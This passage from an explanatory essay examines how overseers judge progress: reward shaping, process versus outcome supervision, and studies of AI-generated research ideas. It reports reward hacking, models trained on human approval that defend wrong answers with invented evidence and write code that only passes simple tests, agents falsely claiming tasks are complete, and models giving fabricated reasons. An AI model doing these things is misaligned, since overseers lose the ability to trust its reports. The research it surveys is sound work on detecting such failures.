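The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had written up in the meantime. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and requires that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. MIRI proved that a program can meet this requirement, and that its probabilities then come to reflect many patterns in the statements before anyone has proved them. The program is far too slow for practical use.

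The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone so qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had by then made several other grants in the field. It was still sceptical of the research, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but was now more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

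How much one endorsement should count depends on how many experts the funder consulted. Suppose a suitable expert would be this enthusiastic with probability 0.20 if the research is valuable and 0.05 if it is not. If the funder asks one expert, an enthusiastic answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. If it asks twenty and knows only that at least one was enthusiastic, the ratio is about 1.5. If it learns that exactly one of the twenty was enthusiastic, the ratio is about 0.15, so the answers together count against the research. Open Philanthropy did not say how many comparable experts it had asked, but its remark that it had found no such enthusiast before suggests that it had asked others.

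Open Philanthropy still had good reasons to take the endorsement seriously. Most of the 2016 reviewers had never seen logical induction, so they had not rejected the result that the new reviewer praised. And when a funder is paying for a small chance of a very large benefit, one well-informed enthusiast can matter more than the average opinion. ARPA-E took similar risks on proposals that divided its reviewers, but it set technical milestones and could end a project early, whereas Open Philanthropy committed for three years to research that had no such milestones.

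The review also seems to have been stronger evidence about the work's technical quality than about its relevance, which the advisers had doubted more. Open Philanthropy presented it mainly as resolving its earlier difficulty in judging MIRI's technical work. A theorem can be excellent and still have no effect on whether AI is safe. The endorsement therefore justified a higher opinion of MIRI's researchers, and probably some increase in funding, but it was weak support for giving MIRI two and a half times as much money a year.

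One of MIRI's critics bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would be no more favourable than its last, and lost. The bet had to be about the funder's opinion because nobody could have settled a bet about progress toward the target.

### What MIRI said later

By the time the larger grant arrived, MIRI was changing its research. In 2017 it began mostly unpublished projects that became its largest focus over the next few years. They included a search for new ways to build AI that people could understand and control, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on this work as well as on the agenda the enthusiastic reviewer had praised.

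In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, a problem that was too hard or a flawed underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirms that MIRI was scaling back the research directions it had started in 2017.

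The 2016 reviewers had assessed agent foundations, which MIRI was still pursuing, so MIRI was not admitting here that they had been right. The 2020 update names Kosoy's newer work and a theory by Scott Garrabrant, an author of both "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year. Open Philanthropy was also still supporting MIRI, and gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

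MIRI announced a broader change in January 2024. Its new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would continue some research but expected to give higher priority to policy and public communication, including work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This judgement was about how much time remained and covered every approach to alignment, including those the 2016 advisers had preferred, so it leaves open that some research was on a path to its target but moving too slowly.

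The advisers had thought MIRI's work especially unlikely to help if deep learning drove progress in AI, and deep learning has driven most of that progress since 2016. This makes their judgment about relevance look better, and it shows that MIRI has not shifted the field toward systems with a more principled design, as it had hoped to. But MIRI had argued that building advanced AI without the kind of theory it was seeking would be dangerous. If that is right, the theory may have been necessary even though it was not ready in time to influence how people built AI.

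## Rewarding single steps: what machine learning found

Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research only a few times, and nobody could quickly tell whether its verdicts were right. People who train computer programs can score millions of single steps and find out within days what behaviour the scores produce. Many of them use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained program may never earn it and so never learn. Trainers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

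### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program had to learn to balance and steer at the same time, so they helped it by rewarding it for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away. They report, in a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it collected rewards while getting closer to the goal and lost nothing while getting further away.

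Each rewarded step brought the bicycle nearer the goal, so an overseer who checked the rewards one at a time would have found no mistake in any of them.

### Charging for steps back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. A move from $s$ to a new state $s'$ then earns an extra

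$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. They proved that these extras never change which policy is best, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. They also proved that extras of any other form can change it, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

It is easiest to see why when $\gamma=1$. Over a journey through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the extras add up to

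$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\cdots+\big(\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})\big)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. A loop ends where it started, so its extras add up to zero. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$, and $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. In the long run the extras change the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the program does, so they cannot change which of two policies scores higher.

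In an example task with three states, Start, Middle and Goal, each move subtracts 1 point and reaching Goal adds 10. One trainer adds 3 points for every move towards Goal and nothing for a move back. Another gives the states potentials of 0, 3 and 6 and rewards the change in potential, so a move forward adds 3 points and a move back subtracts 3.

| Route | No extras | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based extras |
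|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Goal | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| One loop between Start and Middle, then Goal | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Ten loops, then Goal | −12 | 24 | −6 |

With the one-way bonus, the program loses 2 points for moves and earns 3 on each loop, so it scores highest by looping forever. If potentials are used instead, every route to Goal gains the same 6 points, so the direct route still scores highest.

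A funder can easily make the first trainer's mistake. Suppose the canister laboratory gets a bonus whenever its corrosion model fits the data better, but loses nothing when new measurements worsen the fit. It could collect bonuses for years by repairing the same model repeatedly. To prevent this, the funder would have to take back as much for a setback as it paid for the gain. That is harder with people than with a simulated bicycle, because a laboratory that expects to lose money for setbacks has a reason to hide them.

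### What a good estimate adds

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but only a good one helps a program find it quickly. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the highest total reward the program can expect from each state onward. The adjusted reward then averages zero for a best action and less than zero for a mistake, so the program doesn't have to wait until the end of the task to learn which move was wrong. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the ideal potential is the chance of success from that state with the best possible play.

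Trainers rarely know that chance, so they have to estimate it. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many moves remained, and used the negative of that number as the potential. Both this potential and one half as large sped up learning.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, proved that these extras have the same effect on learning as starting the program with estimates based on $\Phi$. The extras therefore contain only what the trainer already believed about the task. If the trainer was wrong, the program has to unlearn the error from real outcomes, and it may not get enough of them.

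### Mazes with dead ends near the exit

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published experiments in which the obvious estimate of progress was badly wrong. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train small neural networks to steer a simulated robot out of a maze. Each network in a population steered the robot for a fixed time, and the algorithm bred the next generation from the highest scorers. In one version, a network scored higher the closer the robot finished to the exit. In another, called *novelty search*, it scored higher the further the robot finished from where other robots had ended up, regardless of where the exit was. A third version scored networks at random.

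| What the score rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in 18,274 attempts on average, while rewarding closeness to the exit took 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit did no better than choosing at random.

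The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the exit. A robot that drives into one scores well, but to get out of the maze it would first have to travel through places much further from the exit. The algorithm kept breeding from the robots in the dead ends and discarded those that had started along the right route. Researchers call a problem like this *deceptive*, because some intermediate results that lead nowhere score better than those that lead to the target. Ng's theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees that the best policy stays best but not that a program will find it.

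Lehman and Stanley also found limits to novelty search. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could do something new just by wandering in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness solved it in 2. The measure of novelty mattered too. When it compared only the robots' distances from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

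A research funder is probably closer to the maze without outer walls, because a project can be new and useless in endless ways. Novelty search also needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze, and the experimenters had to check after each one whether the robot had reached the exit. A funder can pay for far fewer attempts, and with a distant target it cannot tell when one has succeeded. The experiments still give it a reason not to put all its money into the approaches that look closest to the target, especially if there are only a few different approaches to try.

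### Grading a language model's reasoning

A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning step by step. Trainers can grade only the complete attempt, often by checking the final answer (*outcome supervision*), or they can grade each step (*process supervision*). Only an outcome grader would reward someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, a correct answer reached by a method that usually fails. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) adds that step grades show the trainer where an attempt went wrong.

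In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on steps with training on final answers alone, using school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer rested on a wrong step. Training on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as training on steps and needed less human labelling, but sound reasoning required either human feedback on steps or a trained model that imitated it. Their best results lowered the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and the rate of faulty reasoning among correct answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

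Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is usually appropriate if there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate the result, and process feedback if there is not. Most of the overseers described so far had no such way, so by this rule they should have judged steps.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tried harder problems, from mathematics competitions, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The team used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts whether each step is correct, and trained an *outcome reward model* only on final answers. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems and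 the outcome reward model for 72.4 percent. The most common answer was correct for 69.6 percent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision at about 8 percent, which fits the ratio of the first two scores, although the difference between them is 5.8 percentage points.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. In place of human labellers, the large process reward model graded one set of solutions, both step by step and as wholes. The team made a third set of grades by checking only the final answers. New reward models trained on the step grades did best at every amount of data tested. Grades for whole solutions also worked better than final-answer checks, probably because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

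In these tests the reward models only chose among solutions that another model had already written. Training that other model to get high step grades would have put much more selection pressure on the solutions.

### Progress as a change in the chance of finishing

A correct step may still be useless. Restating the problem is correct, for example, but gets nobody closer to the answer. In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed measuring a step's progress as

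$$P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{work so far and the new step})-P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{work so far})$$

To estimate the two probabilities, a trainer has a model finish the problem many times from each point and counts how often it gets the right answer. Suppose it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts from a half-written solution. If a substitution raises this to 70, the substitution scores 0.30. Restating the problem leaves the count at 40 and scores 0, while an algebra mistake that lowers it to 5 scores −0.35.

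This reward has the same form as the safe extra rewards for the bicycle, with $\gamma=1$ and the chance of a correct answer as the potential. A model cannot gain reward by making a mistake and then correcting it, because the loss from the mistake cancels the gain from the correction. If the trainer instead rewarded the probability itself after every step, the model could collect more reward by adding harmless lines while its chance of a correct answer stayed high.

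A step's measured value depends on which model finishes the solution. A very strong model may succeed after almost any step, even a bad one, and a very weak model may always fail, so in both cases no step seems to make a difference. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommended a finishing model that is neither too strong nor too weak for the problems, and said it could be weaker than the model being trained. They reported that searching for solutions with this measure was over 8 percent more accurate than searching with outcome reward models, and that training with it needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples.

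Of the measures in these cases, this measure comes closest to showing what an overseer wants to know: whether a step makes success more likely. But a trainer can use it only by finishing the task many times and checking the answer each time.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to reason at length, and explained why it had abandoned process reward models after trying them. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and people could not label enough steps by hand. Finally, a model trained on rewards from a learned model finds ways to earn them without reasoning better, which is known as *reward hacking*. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training.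 DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them.

DeepSeek instead mostly rewarded correct final answers. During training, an early version of R1 went from solving 15.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics contest to solving 71.0 percent. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* supports this choice by proving that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes does not need vastly more data than learning from steps. Both results concern tasks whose outcomes a trainer can score.

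Trainers still use step rewards in 2026, but more cautiously. *VeriGate* (2026) says process reward models help a model learn which steps mattered, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism and replaces the learned reward model with fixed checks that a program can run on each step. These checks are harder to fool, but they test only what someone has written down as a rule.

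The case for partial credit is stronger in tasks that take hours, where all-or-nothing grading gives the same zero to a nearly finished attempt and a useless one. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours each on 77 computing tasks. In 30 of the tasks, a model had to write a program that behaved like a scientific or engineering program it could not see. The average score on these 30 was 0.221 with all-or-nothing grading and 0.653 with credit for completing earlier stages.

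Partial credit was a poor sign that a model would finish, so 0.653 does not mean that the models were about two-thirds of the way there. Of 693 runs that the team followed beyond the first half hour, 267 gained noticeably after that point, but only 60 reached the pass mark after it. Another 65 runs ended clearly below an earlier score, mostly in games and puzzles where later moves can ruin earlier work. A trainer who counted gains and ignored losses would have rewarded these runs for progress they later lost. The team could define sensible stages only because it already had a working version of each program.

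### Rubrics and human approval

Medical advice and research plans have no single correct answer to check against. Trainers increasingly grade such work with a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have another model award points for each item. A rubric for the canister laboratory's next proposal might give 3 points for discussing very old metal, 3 for naming a process that could crack the alloy, and 4 for a test that could show the alloy will fail. A rubric is more specific than asking whether the proposal is good, and experts can argue about the items before grading starts. The score is still a proxy measure, because a model could learn to include a paragraph for every item without producing a better alloy.

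In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves. They rank the signals these systems learn from, from formal proof checkers (the strongest) to a model's opinion of its own work (the weakest), and find that demonstrated improvements follow roughly the same order. Training a model on its own output works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but works less well elsewhere.

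Asking people instead of a model does not remove the problem. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of human evaluators who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, so the researchers could check the answers themselves. After training, the models' answers won approval more often but were no more accurate, and the evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. The models had learned, for instance, to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

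The same change occurred in the canister example, where laboratories off the path learned to produce matching models. Approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right, and the evaluators could not detect the change. With more time or better tools, they would probably have caught more errors. But the experimenters could measure the damage only because they had the correct answers, and an overseer with a distant target does not have them.

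### Agents that report their own progress

An overseer can also ask the AI system how far it has got. Many companies already rely on such reports when they run *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. The task often ends when the agent reports that it has finished.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested these reports in simulated customer service for a telephone company. Each message from the agent had to end with a label saying whether it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. The team worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated system, without using anything the agent wrote.

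Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, chose an acceptable label more than 90 percent of the time before acting and almost 90 percent after finishing, but only 6 to 12 percent in the middle of the task. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, most of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed, and 10 to 18 percent marked the task as complete too early.

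Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were right 74 to 100 percent of the time in the middle of a task but only 48 to 64 percent of the time at the end, where they labeled finished tasks as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra's figures depend on removing formatting that the test did not allow. Some of the other errors may be reasonable disagreements about whether transferring a customer to a human counts as completing the task.

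In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was still just as unfinished. An agent might reasonably have meant that its own share was done, but an overseer who read only the label would have thought the whole task was complete.

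In the benchmark of three-hour tasks, Li and colleagues found that 92 percent of completion claims came from runs that never passed. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a run continued after each false claim and could make many more. GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 24 claims on each task it failed. Still, a completion claim was very weak evidence of success, and both teams relied on an independent check to discover this.

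These agents only had to report which stage of a routine task they had reached. Judging whether a line of research is on a path to its target is much harder, and an overseer has no simulated system to inspect for the answer.

### Where step values come from

A person or model that grades steps has to learn which steps tend to work. Setlur and colleagues learned this by finishing maths problems and checking the answers. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so trainers have to estimate its value from the outcome of the task. Lightman's labellers could judge a step in algebra without knowing the final answer, but they relied on rules that mathematicians have tested on many finished problems.

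A grader can apply what it learns on one set of tasks to others. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 224 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams that were not in the training data. The process reward model picked the right answer for 72.9 percent of them and the outcome reward model for 63.8 percent. This is encouraging, but exam questions resemble one another, and the team could check their answers too.

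Nobody can train a grader on canisters that have been observed for ten thousand years, but a funder could train one on alloys that engineers have observed for fifty and use it to score each step of the laboratory's work. The funder would then be assuming that whatever helps a metal last fifty years also helps it last ten thousand. If the canister's alloy fails through a process too slow to show up in fifty years, the training data will contain no examples of that process, and the grader will give high scores to steps that do nothing to prevent it.

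## AI-generated research ideas: judged before and after they were tried

Graders can learn only from finished work, and funders rarely pay for work that reviewers disliked. So researchers could compare the NIH panels' scores with results only for funded grants. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning ideas to people, who carried them out regardless of what reviewers had thought of them.

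The ideas came from the group's earlier study of natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Experts wrote some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, wrote the rest. All of them proposed new ways of prompting, or wording a language model's instructions so that it does a task better. Expert reviewers who didn't know who wrote each idea had rated the AI ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work.

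### Carrying out the ideas

Each participant named topics they knew, and the team then assigned them a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Participants had three months and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones, after an average of 103 hours of work. Each handed in their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the projects blind, with four or five reviewers for each.

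| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were tried, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores changed by less than 0.1 on each. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas.

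The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and the difference is statistically significant on all four scores, even after a correction for testing several at once. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is significant on every score except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not independent. When the reviews are averaged for each project, the lead is not significant on any score. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

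### What the first reviewers could not see

The first reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One of them called an AI idea a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Nearly all reviewers of the completed projects discussed the measured results. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea meant to make a model more empathetic, because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, poorly chosen measures and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviews had hardly mentioned.

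Some AI ideas had earned high scores for experiments that were too expensive to run. One idea was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Participants made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

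The researchers also checked whether participants had treated the human and AI ideas differently. Participants made about three changes to each idea in both groups, all to experimental details. Reviewers rated the projects as equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas) and gave both groups the same score for code quality. Participants with AI ideas worked fewer hours on average (94, compared with 113), which might have hurt their results, but they also reported knowing their topics slightly better.

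Even within each group, overall scores before and after execution were barely correlated (−0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas). The samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and noise in the reviews would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, about the same as at some grant agencies, the measured correlation would be only about 0.5 even if both sets of reviewers were judging the same merit.

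The study covered only ideas about prompting, all generated by one fairly old model, so ideas from newer models may not show the same gap. But it suggests that experts can be poor at predicting which ideas will work, even when the results come only three months later.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict results better than experts. They collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores. They counted the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner and discarded ties. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the model's original training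 data ended.

The model read descriptions of both methods with the results removed, and had to name the winner. It answered twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and the team counted the pair as wrong if it named different winners. The trained system was right on 77 percent of the pairs. Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52 percent with the same search tool.

For the comparison with people, 25 NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five on each topic. The majority of the five picked the winner in 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system picked it in 29 (64.4 percent). Taking only the best researcher on each topic raises the human figure to 60 percent, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their results on these same pairs. A difference of seven pairs is also too small to show how large the system's advantage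 is. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, much less than a grant reviewer would.

Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it, so the researchers had little shared sense of which method would win. Mathematically complex methods that performed worse often misled them, but mostly did not mislead the system. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea also had little effect on the system.

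Finally, the team tried the system on 33 unpublished pairs from the study in which people carried out human and AI ideas. Each pair consisted of a new idea and the existing method it was meant to beat. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6 percent). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Always choosing the existing method might also do well. If 60 percent of the new ideas lost, for example, that rule would be right 60 percent of the time.

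Every pair has a winner, even if neither idea is worth pursuing, and a funder often needs to turn down both. A funder also can't learn from a correct choice how large the difference is, whether it justifies the cost, or whether the benchmarks measure anything important. Funders have to recognise ideas that people tried, failed to get working and never wrote up, but the main test contained few of these because its methods came from published papers.

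### A smaller model and a different field

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model could learn the same task. They built 11,488 pairs from public rankings of NLP methods and trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It was right on 77.1 percent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5, which had no training on such pairs. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, because a model again had to give the right answer in both orders. The small model was right on about 85 percent of pairs with widely different results, but on 71 percent of the closest ones.

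The advantage largely disappeared outside NLP. On pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, most of the trained versions scored 46 to 49 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46. Training still helped, since the untrained small model scored below 13 percent, but it did not produce a better judge than a general-purpose model.

Mule and colleagues also trained versions that explained their choices, because an overseer might want to check the reasoning. Some learned to give empty explanations. One version sometimes gave recency as the reason an idea was better, although the descriptions contained no dates. The training rewarded correct choices, so the model could be rewarded without giving a good reason.

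### Approving one proposal at a time

Models tend to approve too many research ideas when they judge each one without a rival to compare it to. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 leading models to judge whether 1,099 research proposals used sound methods. With ordinary instructions, the models on average approved 74 percent of the proposals they should have rejected.

An approval at that rate is very weak evidence. Even if the models approved every sound proposal, an approval would be only 1.35 times as likely for a sound proposal as for an unsound one. It would raise a funder's probability that a proposal is sound from 0.50 to 0.57. Rejections could be more useful. If the models rejected 5 percent of sound proposals and 26 percent of unsound ones, a rejection would be about five times as likely for an unsound proposal as for a sound one.

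Stricter instructions reduced the false approvals but made the models reject many more sound proposals. Ho and colleagues used reviewers' ratings to decide which proposals were sound, and did not carry the proposals out. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reviewers' mistakes, though reviewer error alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate of approval.

Other tests also measure agreement with people instead of results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced researchers. People did better here than the NLP experts did at predicting benchmark results, but the questions were very different. Researchers can be good at predicting one another's preferences but bad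 at predicting which experiments will work. The test also kept only preferences that researchers felt strongly about, which probably made agreement easier.

*TastyBench* instead asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Leading models did badly. The result is hard to interpret, though, because its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good judgement.

### Choosing experiments

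Researchers usually learn from each experiment before choosing the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the same system wrote their code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and last up to 120 hours in total.

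The main measure was how much computing time a model needed to reach a given score, compared with the best expert. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

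The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also had a model check 540 of the submitted solutions for new ideas. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions.

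In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the model that proposed it set a numerical threshold for the result and gave a probability of reaching it. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those the models had ranked last.

The models' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. Predicting the average success rate from the other papers for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the forecasts contained some information. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so the proposing model's literature search and access to the paper's code did not measurably improve its forecasts.

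Each model proposed five experiments at a time and ranked them. In 38 percent of cases, its top-ranked experiment was the one that three AI auditors later found most valuable, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. The first experiment the model wrote down matched about as often, so the ranking may have added nothing. Models also tended to favour safe experiments. Their top-ranked experiments reached the threshold 47 percent of the time, and their bottom-ranked ones 29 percent.

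Reaching a threshold is a poor measure of an experiment's worth, because the model sets the threshold itself. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same claim, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. A funder who rewarded passes would encourage easy thresholds. The same kind of selection pressure made the canister laboratories' matching models less informative. Kanke used AI systems for all the judgements of quality, with no human comparison, so the study cannot show whether people would have chosen better.

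Even modest forecasting skill can save computing time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent a model that predicted which of its many candidate solutions were worth testing fully. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning problems rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

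### From short experiments to long programmes

These tests were possible because somebody could get the answers quickly, or already had them:

| Test | Source of the correct answer | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Blind reviews of finished projects | About three months |
| Wen and colleagues, main test | Benchmark results in published papers | None |
| Mule and colleagues | Public rankings of methods | None |
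| Jaffe and Sherburn | Scores on test data hidden from the model | Up to five days |
| Kanke, forecasts | Whether a measured number reached its threshold | Usually under an hour |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' ratings | None |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preferences | None |

There is a reasonable argument that skill on such tests should carry over to long programmes. A twenty-year programme consists largely of short experiments, and a group that chooses each one well should learn more for the same money and abandon bad approaches sooner. Models can also practise on thousands of finished experiments, while a human reviewer may see only a few long programmes end in a career.

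But this helps only if short-term success is a good guide to long-term success. Let $a$ be the probability that a forecaster picks the idea that does better in the short term, and $q$ the probability that this idea is also the better one for the target. If the two are independent, the forecaster picks the better idea for the target with probability

$$aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.77, as in the larger tests on pairs, and $q$ is 0.6. The forecaster then picks the better long-term idea only 55 percent of the time. Perfect short-term forecasts would raise this to 60 percent. If $q$ were 0.9, the same forecaster would be right 72 percent of the time. The tests measure $a$ but not $q$, and a funder with a distant target needs to know both.

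If $q$ is below 0.5, better short-term forecasts make the choice worse. For example, someone who could perfectly predict which treatment would suppress extra heartbeats would have chosen encainide or flecainide over a placebo, and more patients would have died.

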